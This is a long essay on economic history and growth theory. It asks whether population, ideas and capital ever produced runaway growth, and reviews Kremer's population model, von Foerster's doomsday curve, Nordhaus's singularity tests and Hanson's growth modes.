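Output rises more than in proportion to capital only if γ is above 2/3, so doubling the market would have to raise productivity by at least 59%. No estimate is close to that. In a 2004 review of studies of cities, Stuart Rosenthal and William Strange put the gain from doubling a city's size at roughly 3 to 8%. Cities are an imperfect stand-in for markets because goods are traded between cities, but these gains are far below 59%.

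Weak increasing returns matter little while labour is scarce, but they can make growth accelerate if machines replace labour. Output is then proportional to capital even without gains from specialisation, so any such gain, however small, speeds up growth. If each doubling of the market raised productivity by 5%, growth in the automated economy in the table would start at 5% a year, and output would reach infinity after about 180 years.

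Kenneth Arrow's 1962 theory of learning by doing has a similar limit. Arrow began with the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years without significant new investment. He assumed that workers and engineers learn from every new machine installed, and that other firms can use most of what they learn. But he also assumed that the gains from learning are less than proportional to investment, so long-run growth in his model still depends on a growing workforce.

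Paul Romer's work on ideas, from 1986 and 1990, gives the best reason to expect increasing returns. Only one factory at a time can use a particular lathe, but any number of factories can use its design. Doubling the number of factories, machines and workers therefore doubles output with existing designs. If the designs also become twice as good, output quadruples. Romer noticed that markets have trouble supporting this process, because a firm that has to share its discovery with every competitor can't recover the cost of making it. Patents and trade secrets solve part of the problem, but they depend on courts, so this kind of growth requires more than markets.

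The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets out when ideas would make growth explode. Suppose a fixed share of output pays for research, and new knowledge flows in proportion to that spending raised to the power β. With a constant workforce, the growth rate of knowledge A is then proportional to A^(β−1). This is the familiar growth equation with B = β − 1, and it has a finite-time singularity if β is above 1. Nordhaus writes that empirical economists have not taken this possibility seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated in recent years and partly because it rests on the assumption that research never has diminishing returns.

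Roodman argues that growth can accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find, provided that capital and labour grow along with technology. But labour means people, and whether the population responds to the size of the economy depends on births and deaths, which the theory of capital can't explain.

Evidence from the United States since the Second World War gives little support to the idea that capital growth accelerates by itself. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026), a preprint, distinguishes cheaper capital from capital that produces more per dollar. Electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made it cheaper to add capacity, which kept investment going. If each dollar of new capital had also become 1% more productive every year, the growth rate should have nearly doubled within about 13 years, the typical life of a machine or building in the model. The preprint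 finds no such acceleration in 75 years of data.

### When investment outruns patience

Accumulation also depends on people's willingness to save. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treated growth as a market for investment capital, in which technology determines which projects are worth doing and human preferences determine how much people will save to fund them. Most people would rather have something now than later, so they require a return on their savings. Hanson set the base return for waiting at 3% a year and added the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If consumption per person grows at 2%, the required return is 5%.

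In this model the economy has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, better technology leads people to save more, and the rate of return barely moves because savers are fairly easy to attract. But saving is limited because investors keep only part of the return on a project, since others copy their ideas or benefit in other ways. The share of capital used to make more capital can rise only as high as the share of the return that investors keep. In the fast mode, saving is near this limit, impatience no longer holds growth down, and the growth rate depends on how good the available projects are.

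If x is saving as a fraction of that ceiling and n is population growth, Hanson's equations give

total growth = x · (3% − n) / (1 − x)

In 1995, population was growing at 1.4% a year and Hanson estimated x at 68%, which gives total growth of 3.4%. If x were 90%, growth would be 14%, and at 99% it would be 158%. Hanson estimated that x had risen from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905. Extending the trend, he suggested that the economy might reach the fast mode around 2150.

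He did not think one new technology was likely to get it there sooner. The return that matters is the one on the worst project anyone funds, because very profitable opportunities attract a race. Microsoft's position in operating systems, for example, was enormously valuable, but rivals had spent heavily trying to win it, and their efforts used up much of the gain. By Hanson's figures, the worst project returned about 10% in 1995, counting benefits to outsiders, and would have to return 32% for x to reach 90%. A technology could raise the return that far only by improving almost every kind of capital, because otherwise bottlenecks appear. Hanson thought even free electricity generation would make only a minor difference at first, because most of what consumers pay is for delivery.

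Hanson's extrapolation to 2150 rests on weak inputs. The figure for 1750 comes from two countries, and he chose the share of returns that investors keep (half) "somewhat arbitrarily". The world has also been moving away from the fast mode by his measure, x, which is total growth divided by the required return. With population now growing at about 0.9% a year and consumption per person still growing at about 2%, x is 58%, ten percentage points lower than in 1995. The conditions he listed hold up better than the extrapolation, and he concluded that no technology had yet met them.

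### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether cheap computing would gradually replace labour. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution. If firms respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers' share of total costs rises, the elasticity is above one. If the share falls, the elasticity is below one, and the work computers can't do then limits growth. Nordhaus gives the example of nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", people who could add long columns of figures in their heads. They earned a premium until mechanical calculators made the skill worthless. Carpentry and nursing have been much harder to replace.

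In his simulation, the workforce is constant, the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Little happens for decades, but after about 70 years growth goes off the chart. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that, oddly, growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. The automated economy in the table shows why. If its machines became 10% more productive each year, the figure of 0.4 would rise to about 1.04 in ten years, and capital would then grow at 21% a year instead of 5%. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output does not become infinite on any particular date. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output does become infinite at a finite date, because the economy produces the data that make its capital more productive, so growth in each speeds up growth in the other.

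Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital receives about 80% of all income. He then proposed six signs that an economy is approaching this point and looked for them in American data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped, because it is hard to measure |
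| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative: the ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Dropped, because it could move either way |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of the capital stock | Positive, but slow | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
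| Unmeasured gains from computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Two of the six tests are weakly positive, and Nordhaus extrapolated the trends behind them. If capital's share of income kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the published version, Nordhaus (2021).

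He also checked whether growth might accelerate because consumers spend more and more of their money in industries where productivity grows fast. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets over time, which reduced growth by only about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift toward fast-growing industries could not have raised overall growth above that of the fastest industry.

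The tests are better at showing that no runaway was under way than at estimating when one might begin. Nordhaus drew straight lines through the two positive trends, but in his simulation capital's share rises faster as growth picks up. If the model is right, a straight line gives too late a date. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that he relied on a fairly small amount of recent data. A rising ratio of capital to output may even be the wrong sign to test for, because the Stanford researchers expect that in an automated economy each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would lower the ratio.

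Stanford's tracker keeps three of the six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. An undated earlier version had the same ratings, except that interest rates were neutral instead of mild.

"Strong evidence" here means less than it seems to, because the researchers compare each indicator with its trend level in 2010. A share that has risen slowly for decades can therefore get the top rating without speeding up. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are of this kind. Output and productivity, where a runaway would eventually have to appear, were rated neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

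Economists disagree about the latest productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, though he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, estimated growth of 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Even the higher figure would have been ordinary in the 1950s. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens the recent gains to those of 2009, when hours worked fell faster than output, rather than those of the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5% a year.

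### Bubbles

Prices in financial markets sometimes accelerate. A rising share price attracts buyers, who push it up further, and the faster rise attracts more of them. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette described such episodes with an equation that has a finite-time singularity. In the equation, the price climbs ever more steeply as a critical date approaches, with oscillations that come closer together. At that date the price is still finite but its slope is infinite, and a crash is most likely around then. They reported this pattern before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and in 2001 they fitted similar curves to world population and output.

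The fits are less impressive than they look, because the usual version of the equation has seven adjustable numbers and can follow many curves. Roodman complains that studies fitting such curves to world history typically don't explain their methods precisely or give margins of error. Forecasting is a harder test, and in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou expected American shares to keep falling into 2004, but a long recovery began in 2003.

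A bubble can accelerate because a price, unlike a factory's capacity, can double without anyone building anything. A share that pays 5 dollars a year yields 5% at a price of 100 dollars. If the price doubles three times to 800 dollars and the payment stays the same, the yield falls to about 0.6%, and the owner can make a good return only by selling at a still higher price. Eventually the buyers run out. During Britain's railway mania, share prices roughly doubled in the two years to 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850. The railways took longer to build than the prices took to collapse, and thousands of miles of new track remained in use after the speculators had gone.

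## Did population and ideas drive each other upward, and why did the acceleration stop?

Capital alone could not produce runaway growth because it depended on workers and ideas that investment did not supply. For most of history, a larger economy did supply them. More food kept more children alive, and some of those children grew up to find better ways of producing food. In economists' models of this loop, the growth rate rises with size, which makes the loop the best candidate for a past singularity in the finite-time sense. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, recently enough that we have good records to explain why.

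### More people, more ideas, more food

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows until food runs short. When a better plough raises the harvest, people eat well for a while, more of their children survive, and the larger population uses up the gain. The second is that a larger population contains more potential inventors, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions and, as in Romer's theory, everyone can use them all.

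A few lines of algebra turn these assumptions into a law of growth. Let p be population and A the level of technology, with a fixed amount of land. Output is A · p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is output divided by p, or A · p^(α−1). In Malthus's world it always returns to the same level, so population has to rise just enough to cancel any improvement in technology:

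growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

If 1 − α is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. And if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate g · p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Hence

growth rate of p = g · p / (1 − α)

Everything on the right-hand side except p is constant, so the population growth rate is proportional to population. This is the growth equation with a scale effect (B) of 1, so it has a finite-time singularity.

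The Malthusian half of the model has good support. Economists who compared regions in the year 1500 found that better technology went with denser population but not with higher income per person. The other half, that more people produce more ideas, is harder to test. Collins argues in *More people, more ideas* that a hundred people must have more ideas than one, even if returns diminish. That is surely right, but in the model they have a hundred times as many.

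Kremer therefore relaxed the assumption and supposed that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so each new invention is a smaller percentage gain than the last. With the same α, population growth is then proportional to p^(2/3), and it still accelerates. He also considered crowding, since more people on the same land are poorer and may have less time to invent. An increase in population would reduce the total number of inventions only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

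A rival theory is that advances in technology speed up further progress, regardless of population size. For this theory to match the history of population, each doubling of technology would have to make technical progress about eight times as fast. Kremer ruled it out because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War and progress did not speed up nearly that much.

### What the population figures show

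Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for every additional billion people, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with that slope.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth at 0.524% per billion people | Yearly growth that followed |
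|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The match is close from 1500 to 1900, but the overall result depends on how the periods are weighted and which dates are used. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share of variation that population explained fell from 92% to 62%. When he used only 11 evenly spaced dates, the slope doubled to 1.11.

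The ancient figures are also guesswork. Kremer pointed out that random errors would count against his theory, because underestimating the population at one date makes a small population seem to grow too fast afterward. But this argument doesn't apply to errors that several estimates share, and other data sets offer little independent confirmation. Kremer's figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones, and What We Owe the Future notes that Maddison's do too.

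Kremer's model fits prehistory worst. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology barely advanced for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. The model does predict slow progress when the population is small. But it also implies that a population of 4 million would take about 24,000 years to double, whereas in Kremer's own table it took only about 6,000 years after 10,000 BCE. Farming evidently sped up growth in a way that population size alone doesn't explain.

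The economist Charles Jones simulated growth since 25,000 BCE and reached a similar conclusion about population. In his simulation, the number of new ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. A larger population accounted for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 came from devoting a larger share of resources to rewarding inventors. On that account, the feedback between population and ideas required patents, prizes and secure property as well as more people.

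### Five regions cut off by the sea

We can't use world totals to separate the effect of population from that of everything else that grew alongside it, such as trade and writing. Comparing countries doesn't help, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it makes better use of technology, most of which other people invented. So he needed to compare populations that could not learn from each other.

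When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas off from Eurasia, Tasmania from Australia, and little Flinders Island from Tasmania. At the time, people in all these places lived by foraging with stone tools. If larger populations make faster progress, the largest landmass, which had room for the most people, should have been furthest ahead when Europeans began to reconnect these places around 1500.

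| Region | Land area (square km) | People per square km, about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.4 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 1,300 | None |

Technology followed roughly the same order. Eurasia had iron, printing and gunpowder. The Americas had cities and intensive farming but no iron tools or wheeled transport. Australians foraged with boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

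This is better evidence than the world totals, but there are only five cases, and the figures are rough. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would reverse the expected order. The American figure is based on a population of only 14 million. Many recent estimates are closer to 60 million, or 1.6 people per square kilometre, which is still only a third of the density of Eurasia and Africa.

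Larger landmasses had other advantages. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had most of the large animals and many of the cereals that people could domesticate, and that crops spread easily from east to west because the climate changes little in that direction. His account explains the gap between Eurasia and Australia at least as well as the number of inventors does.

Tasmania is the hardest case for Diamond, because its people seem to have lost skills they once had, including making bone tools. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed this to imperfect copying. Most pupils end up worse than their teacher, and a small population has fewer exceptional pupils to make up the loss. Some archaeologists reply that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that larger populations progressed faster, but it doesn't show that progress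 was exactly proportional to population.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found the same pattern in *Doomsday* (1960), 33 years before Kremer and without an economic model. They argued that crowding slows growth in most species, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle, but that people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. Greater numbers might then help more than they hurt.

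They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another, and fitted a curve:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve's typical error was about 7%. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose Friday the 13th, his birthday. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if they had known the population figures up to their own time. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

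Von Foerster and colleagues joked in the paper, but their argument for population control was serious. They accepted that technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed, so they expected no famine. Instead, they predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by limiting families to slightly more than two children.

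Two weeks later, Science News ran the prediction under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Critics objected that people can multiply only so fast, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) recounts. The objection is strong because the formula implies yearly growth of about 1 divided by the number of years left before the predicted date, which comes to 4% in 2002 and 10% in 2017. Kenya's population around 1980, one of the fastest-growing ever recorded, grew by slightly less than 4% a year. The whole world could hardly have grown faster, so the curve was bound to fail by about 2002 even if nobody had wanted smaller families.

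Until then it did remarkably well.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades, world population stayed ahead of the doomsday curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom UA.News quotes in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that the curve beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and that population began to lag behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, found population still ahead in 1994. By the published formula, population fell behind the curve at about that time.

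The date has now passed. The formula gave a population of 179 billion for a year before that date and an infinite population for the day itself. The actual population was about 8.3 billion, according to Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

### A shorter acceleration, and a premature peak

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by population. Under strictly hyperbolic growth, this falls in a straight line to zero on the doomsday date, so any departure is easy to see.

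His line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 3000 BCE, population grew at a nearly constant rate and doubled about every 1,900 years. The growth rate then rose, but so slowly that population would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which moved that date to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population for the next three centuries. He thinks fuel supported more people, who then extracted more fuel. That is plausible, but two quantities that both rise for 300 years will match fairly well even if neither causes the other.

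If he is right, the fast acceleration lasted three centuries instead of a million years, and something outside Kremer's simple equation raised its pace. Both the acceleration and the break at its end still appear in the new data.

Yakovenko's forecast has fared worse. He replaced the approach to infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. World population already exceeds that peak and is still growing by about 70 million a year. The forecast fall is steep because he assumed, without using data on births, that the curve would come down much as it went up. The United Nations, which projects from births, deaths and the ages of people now alive, expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége* (2026). Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak to earlier dates, and acknowledges that his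 own date could be a decade or two early.

### Why more output stopped producing more people

The loop broke at the link between output and population, through a change demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, hygiene and medicine improve, and population grows quickly because parents keep having as many children as before. Birth rates fall later, and population growth slows.

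Origo attributes the population explosion to more children surviving, not to couples deciding to have more. Around 1800, more than 40% of children died before age five, compared with about 4% today. Parents who expect their children to live need fewer births to have the family they want, and contraception has made it easier to stop having children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Estimates of when world population growth peaked range from the early 1960s to 1968.

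Kremer showed that his loop could end itself. Population can't grow infinitely fast, whatever the food supply. Suppose the limit is 2% a year. If 1 − α is one-third, population growth at that rate offsets technological progress of 0.67% a year, and any faster progress must raise income per person. In the accelerating phase, technological progress keeps speeding up, so it eventually exceeds 0.67% and people start to get richer. Richer people tend to have fewer children, though economists still argue about why. When wages are high, parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare, especially once women can earn more. Parents also spend more on educating each child and rely less on their children for support in old age.

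Income can't be the whole explanation. French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, before France had industrialised, and in Bangladesh they fell sharply while the country was still very poor. Whatever the cause, a family that doubles its income today does not usually have twice as many children, so the next generation contains no more inventors than it would have otherwise.

### Why income per person did not accelerate either

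The fact that population growth stopped accelerating doesn't by itself explain why technical progress did too. The world has more than twice as many people as in 1960, and far more of them are scientists and engineers. In Kremer's simplest model, technical progress should now be more than twice as fast as it was then. Yet growth in American income per person has averaged about 1.7% a year since 1820, as Roodman notes, with no lasting acceleration.

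Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues proposed an answer in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each one's productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By the time they wrote, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

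Productivity here means percentage improvement per researcher, because whether growth accelerates depends on the percentage. A 1% improvement is a larger achievement in a large economy than in a small one, so researchers may not have become any less useful even if their productivity by this measure has fallen.

Jones had already built the pattern into a model in the 1990s. In his version,

growth rate of A = g · p / A^(1−φ)

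where p now stands for the number of researchers. The number φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people to find more. If φ is 1, the equation is the same as Kremer's. If φ is less than 1, a fixed number of researchers achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology growth settles at 2% a year, which is 1% divided by 1 − φ. If technology grew faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than the number of researchers, and growth would slow again. Steady growth in the number of researchers therefore produces steady growth in income. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology follows the growth equation with B = −0.5, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

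The same equation produces accelerating growth under Malthusian conditions, where better technology leads to more people and so more researchers. Population growth is then proportional to p^0.83. The difficulty of finding ideas therefore became decisive only once extra output no longer led to a larger population.

Roodman finds this explanation of steady growth incomplete. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about the same rate. This is partly because Americans use ideas from everywhere, so their growth depends on the number of researchers worldwide, and partly because a rising share of people went into research. Jones estimated in 2002 that more education and more intensive research together accounted for about 80% of American growth per person between 1950 and 1993. These increases can't go on for ever,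 since not everyone can be a researcher, so the steadiness of the past two centuries may have been partly luck. In 2022 Jones modelled a shrinking world population and found that knowledge levels off and living standards stop rising.

### Cancelled, past its peak, or paused?

In 2019 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had answered Ted Chiang, argued that the singularity had been cancelled around 1960. He plotted the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020. Doubling times shrank along a nearly straight line until the middle of the twentieth century, then stopped shrinking. Had the line continued, it would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. He thought the trend ended because industrial societies turned extra output into machines such as tractors, whereas farming societies had turned it into more people, who could invent things.

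A reader objected that the picture depended on counting back from 2020. Counting back from 2100 instead bunches the recent points together, and a straight line nearly passes through them. Alexander replied with a graph that used the size of the economy instead of the date, and the break was still there. His explanation agrees well with Jones's equation, although he called much of the essay very speculative.

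The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, interprets the doomsday date as an inflection point, where a long acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He finds that von Foerster's curve fits population very closely from 1000 to 1970 and dates the change to about 1973. He also examines two lists of milestones in the history of life and humanity, which different people compiled from different sources. The lists fit almost the same equation, with singularities in 2027 and 2029, and Korotayev expects evolution on Earth to slow down around then, much as population growth has.

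The population part of his case is solid. The milestones are weaker evidence, because people notice recent events in more detail than distant ones. A list that includes the information revolution and the steam engine alongside the first mammals will have gaps that shrink towards the present, whatever the true pace of change. Korotayev shared these doubts at first but changed his mind when the two lists gave such similar results. But lists compiled by people looking back from the same period can share the same bias.

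On the third view, the acceleration has only paused. Roodman considers it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. Alexander's account also allows for the loop to restart if money could again buy more researchers, perhaps in the form of AI. In Jones's equation, the condition is that extra output adds to the number of minds doing research, whether or not those minds are human.

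Korotayev and Alexander largely agree about what happened to population but differ about what might replace it, and figures from before 1973 can't settle that disagreement. "Cancelled" describes the human loop better than "paused" because no large country has brought its birth rate back to anything like its old level.

### Can it count if it stopped?

No population or economy can reach infinity, so a past acceleration should be judged by whether it went far enough, before it stopped, to break with earlier history. Population growth accelerated from about 0.3% a year after 1700 to 2% after 1960. But the population grew only fivefold in between, and the growth rate has since fallen by more than half, so this was not a lasting jump.

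People did not lose control of population growth altogether, since they were able to stop its acceleration without anyone directing them. Nobody built von Foerster's peoplo-stat, although China and India tried coercive versions. The worldwide fall in births came mostly from the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of couples.

World output is better evidence, since by Roodman's figures it grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. But it grew only about elevenfold from 1820 to 1960, then about ninefold from 1960 to 2019, when growth was no longer speeding up. Steady growth therefore contributed nearly as much as accelerating growth.

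For thousands of years, inventions left the typical farmer about as poor as before because extra food reliably led to extra people. Ordinary people made large, lasting gains in income only when that loop broke and output began to grow faster than population.

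## Was there one accelerating curve or a few sudden jumps?

World output has grown a hundredfold since 1820, which could be a break with the past or the latest stretch of an acceleration that began thousands of years earlier. If it was all one acceleration, no past event was a singularity. The world economy has only been approaching one, in the finite-time sense, and the Industrial Revolution is when growth became fast enough to notice. But if growth was steady for long periods and then jumped, there have been at least two singularities in the sense of a lasting jump in the growth rate, one when people took up farming and one when they industrialized.

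Both sides agree that modern growth is different. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says it is undisputed that the phase since the Industrial Revolution has been much shorter and much faster than the two before it. It offers the same two explanations.

The two accounts differ mainly on the farming era. If growth followed a smooth curve with a scale effect (B) of 0.55, it should have sped up throughout that era. In the figures Roodman uses, world product rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, so growth should have been about 16 times as fast at the end as at the beginning (150^0.55 ≈ 16). If farming was a single growth mode, the growth rate should have stayed about the same once farming had spread. These predictions are very different, but the evidence for that period is very poor.

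### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, was, as far as he knew, the first to fit a series of steady growth rates to the whole of human history. In its simplest form, his model is a sum:

world product = hunting + farming + industry

Each term grows at its own constant percentage rate. A slow term can dominate for a very long time because it started out larger, while a faster one grows unnoticed and eventually overtakes it. In the made-up example below, an old sector doubles every 900 years and a new one doubles every 15 years.

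| Year | Old sector | New sector | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% a year |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 0.21% a year |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.3% a year |
| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 4.6% a year |

Both sectors grow at constant rates, yet the growth rate of the whole economy rises more than fiftyfold and then levels off. Someone who saw only the figures for years 75 to 225 could easily mistake this for superexponential growth.

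In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. He based the first on population, which he thought rose from about 10,000 to 4 million, or between eight and nine doublings, over the 2 million years in which human ancestors lived by hunting and gathering. Growth was therefore about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast again under industry.

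He called the switches singularities because they were quick compared with what came before. The hunting economy took 250,000 years to double, but the move to farming took only a few thousand. The farming economy took 900 years to double, and the move to industry took a few centuries. A forecaster who waited for the economy to double once more before revising a prediction would have missed the whole change.

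Hanson thinks such switches are rare because an economy has so many parts that greatly improving one does little for the whole. Fire, writing and computers each arrived during an era without changing its growth rate much. Only something that changes nearly every kind of work could move the economy to a new rate.

### A formula for slow and fast switches

The sum with three terms did not fit the data well, so Hanson added a fourth, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. He had no good interpretation for this term. It seemed necessary only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

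So he tried a more flexible formula. With F for farming and I for industry,

world product = (F^a + I^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The overall growth rate is an average of the two separate growth rates, weighted by F^a and I^a.

Hanson's estimate of a was 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He thought the difference made sense, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry improved farming in return. With these values, the weight of the new mode takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. Both periods are shorter than the previous era's doubling time, as he claimed.

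The new formula had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of four terms and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbolic curve has only two or three, so his models should fit better even if they are no closer to the truth.

Hanson preferred the flexible formula, but growth since 2000 has been slower than it implies. The formula gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15, and it has world growth rising from about 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.7% in 2020, and eventually to nearly 12%. In Roodman's series, world product took 19 years to double after 2000, an average of 3.7% a year. Hanson's data included DeLong's allowance for better and more varied goods, but that adds perhaps 0.7 points a year, which is too little to explain the difference. The formula also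 implies that the industrial switch will not be 90% complete until the twenty-third century, so the change it describes is not very sudden.

Hanson ran one test of how well each formula would have forecast past growth, and the sum of four terms did better. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the flexible formula predicted 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold.

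### Two switches and a few guesses

Only two of the 54 data points in Hanson's series are earlier than 10,000 BCE, so nearly all the evidence about the hunting era's growth rate comes from them. They are a population of about 10,000 people two million years ago and one of half a million people at a date he set as 750,000 BCE.

Roodman checked where these figures came from. The first is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which people today descend, so it may leave out many others who were alive at the time. The second comes from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss that seems to contain an arithmetical mistake. Weiss assumed that people occupied 34.5 million square kilometres at a density of 0.28 per square kilometre, which makes about 9.7 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably had an error.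 If there really were 9.7 million people, the population must have shrunk by more than half before farming began, and the hunting era had no steady doubling time.

Roodman's figures for the period are no firmer. He used guesses that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, because nobody had clearly improved on them. They start with 125,000 people a million years ago and imply an average doubling time of about 200,000 years, close to Hanson's. But in Deevey's figures the doubling time gets shorter as the population grows, so the hunting era can look like steady growth or a slow acceleration, depending on whose guesses one uses.

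The pattern also rests on just two switches. Hanson therefore looked for earlier eras, and suggested one of growth in animal brains and perhaps an earlier one of growth in the universe. To estimate how fast brains grew, he combined two fossil trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to the body doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, or 16 times since animals became common in the fossil record.

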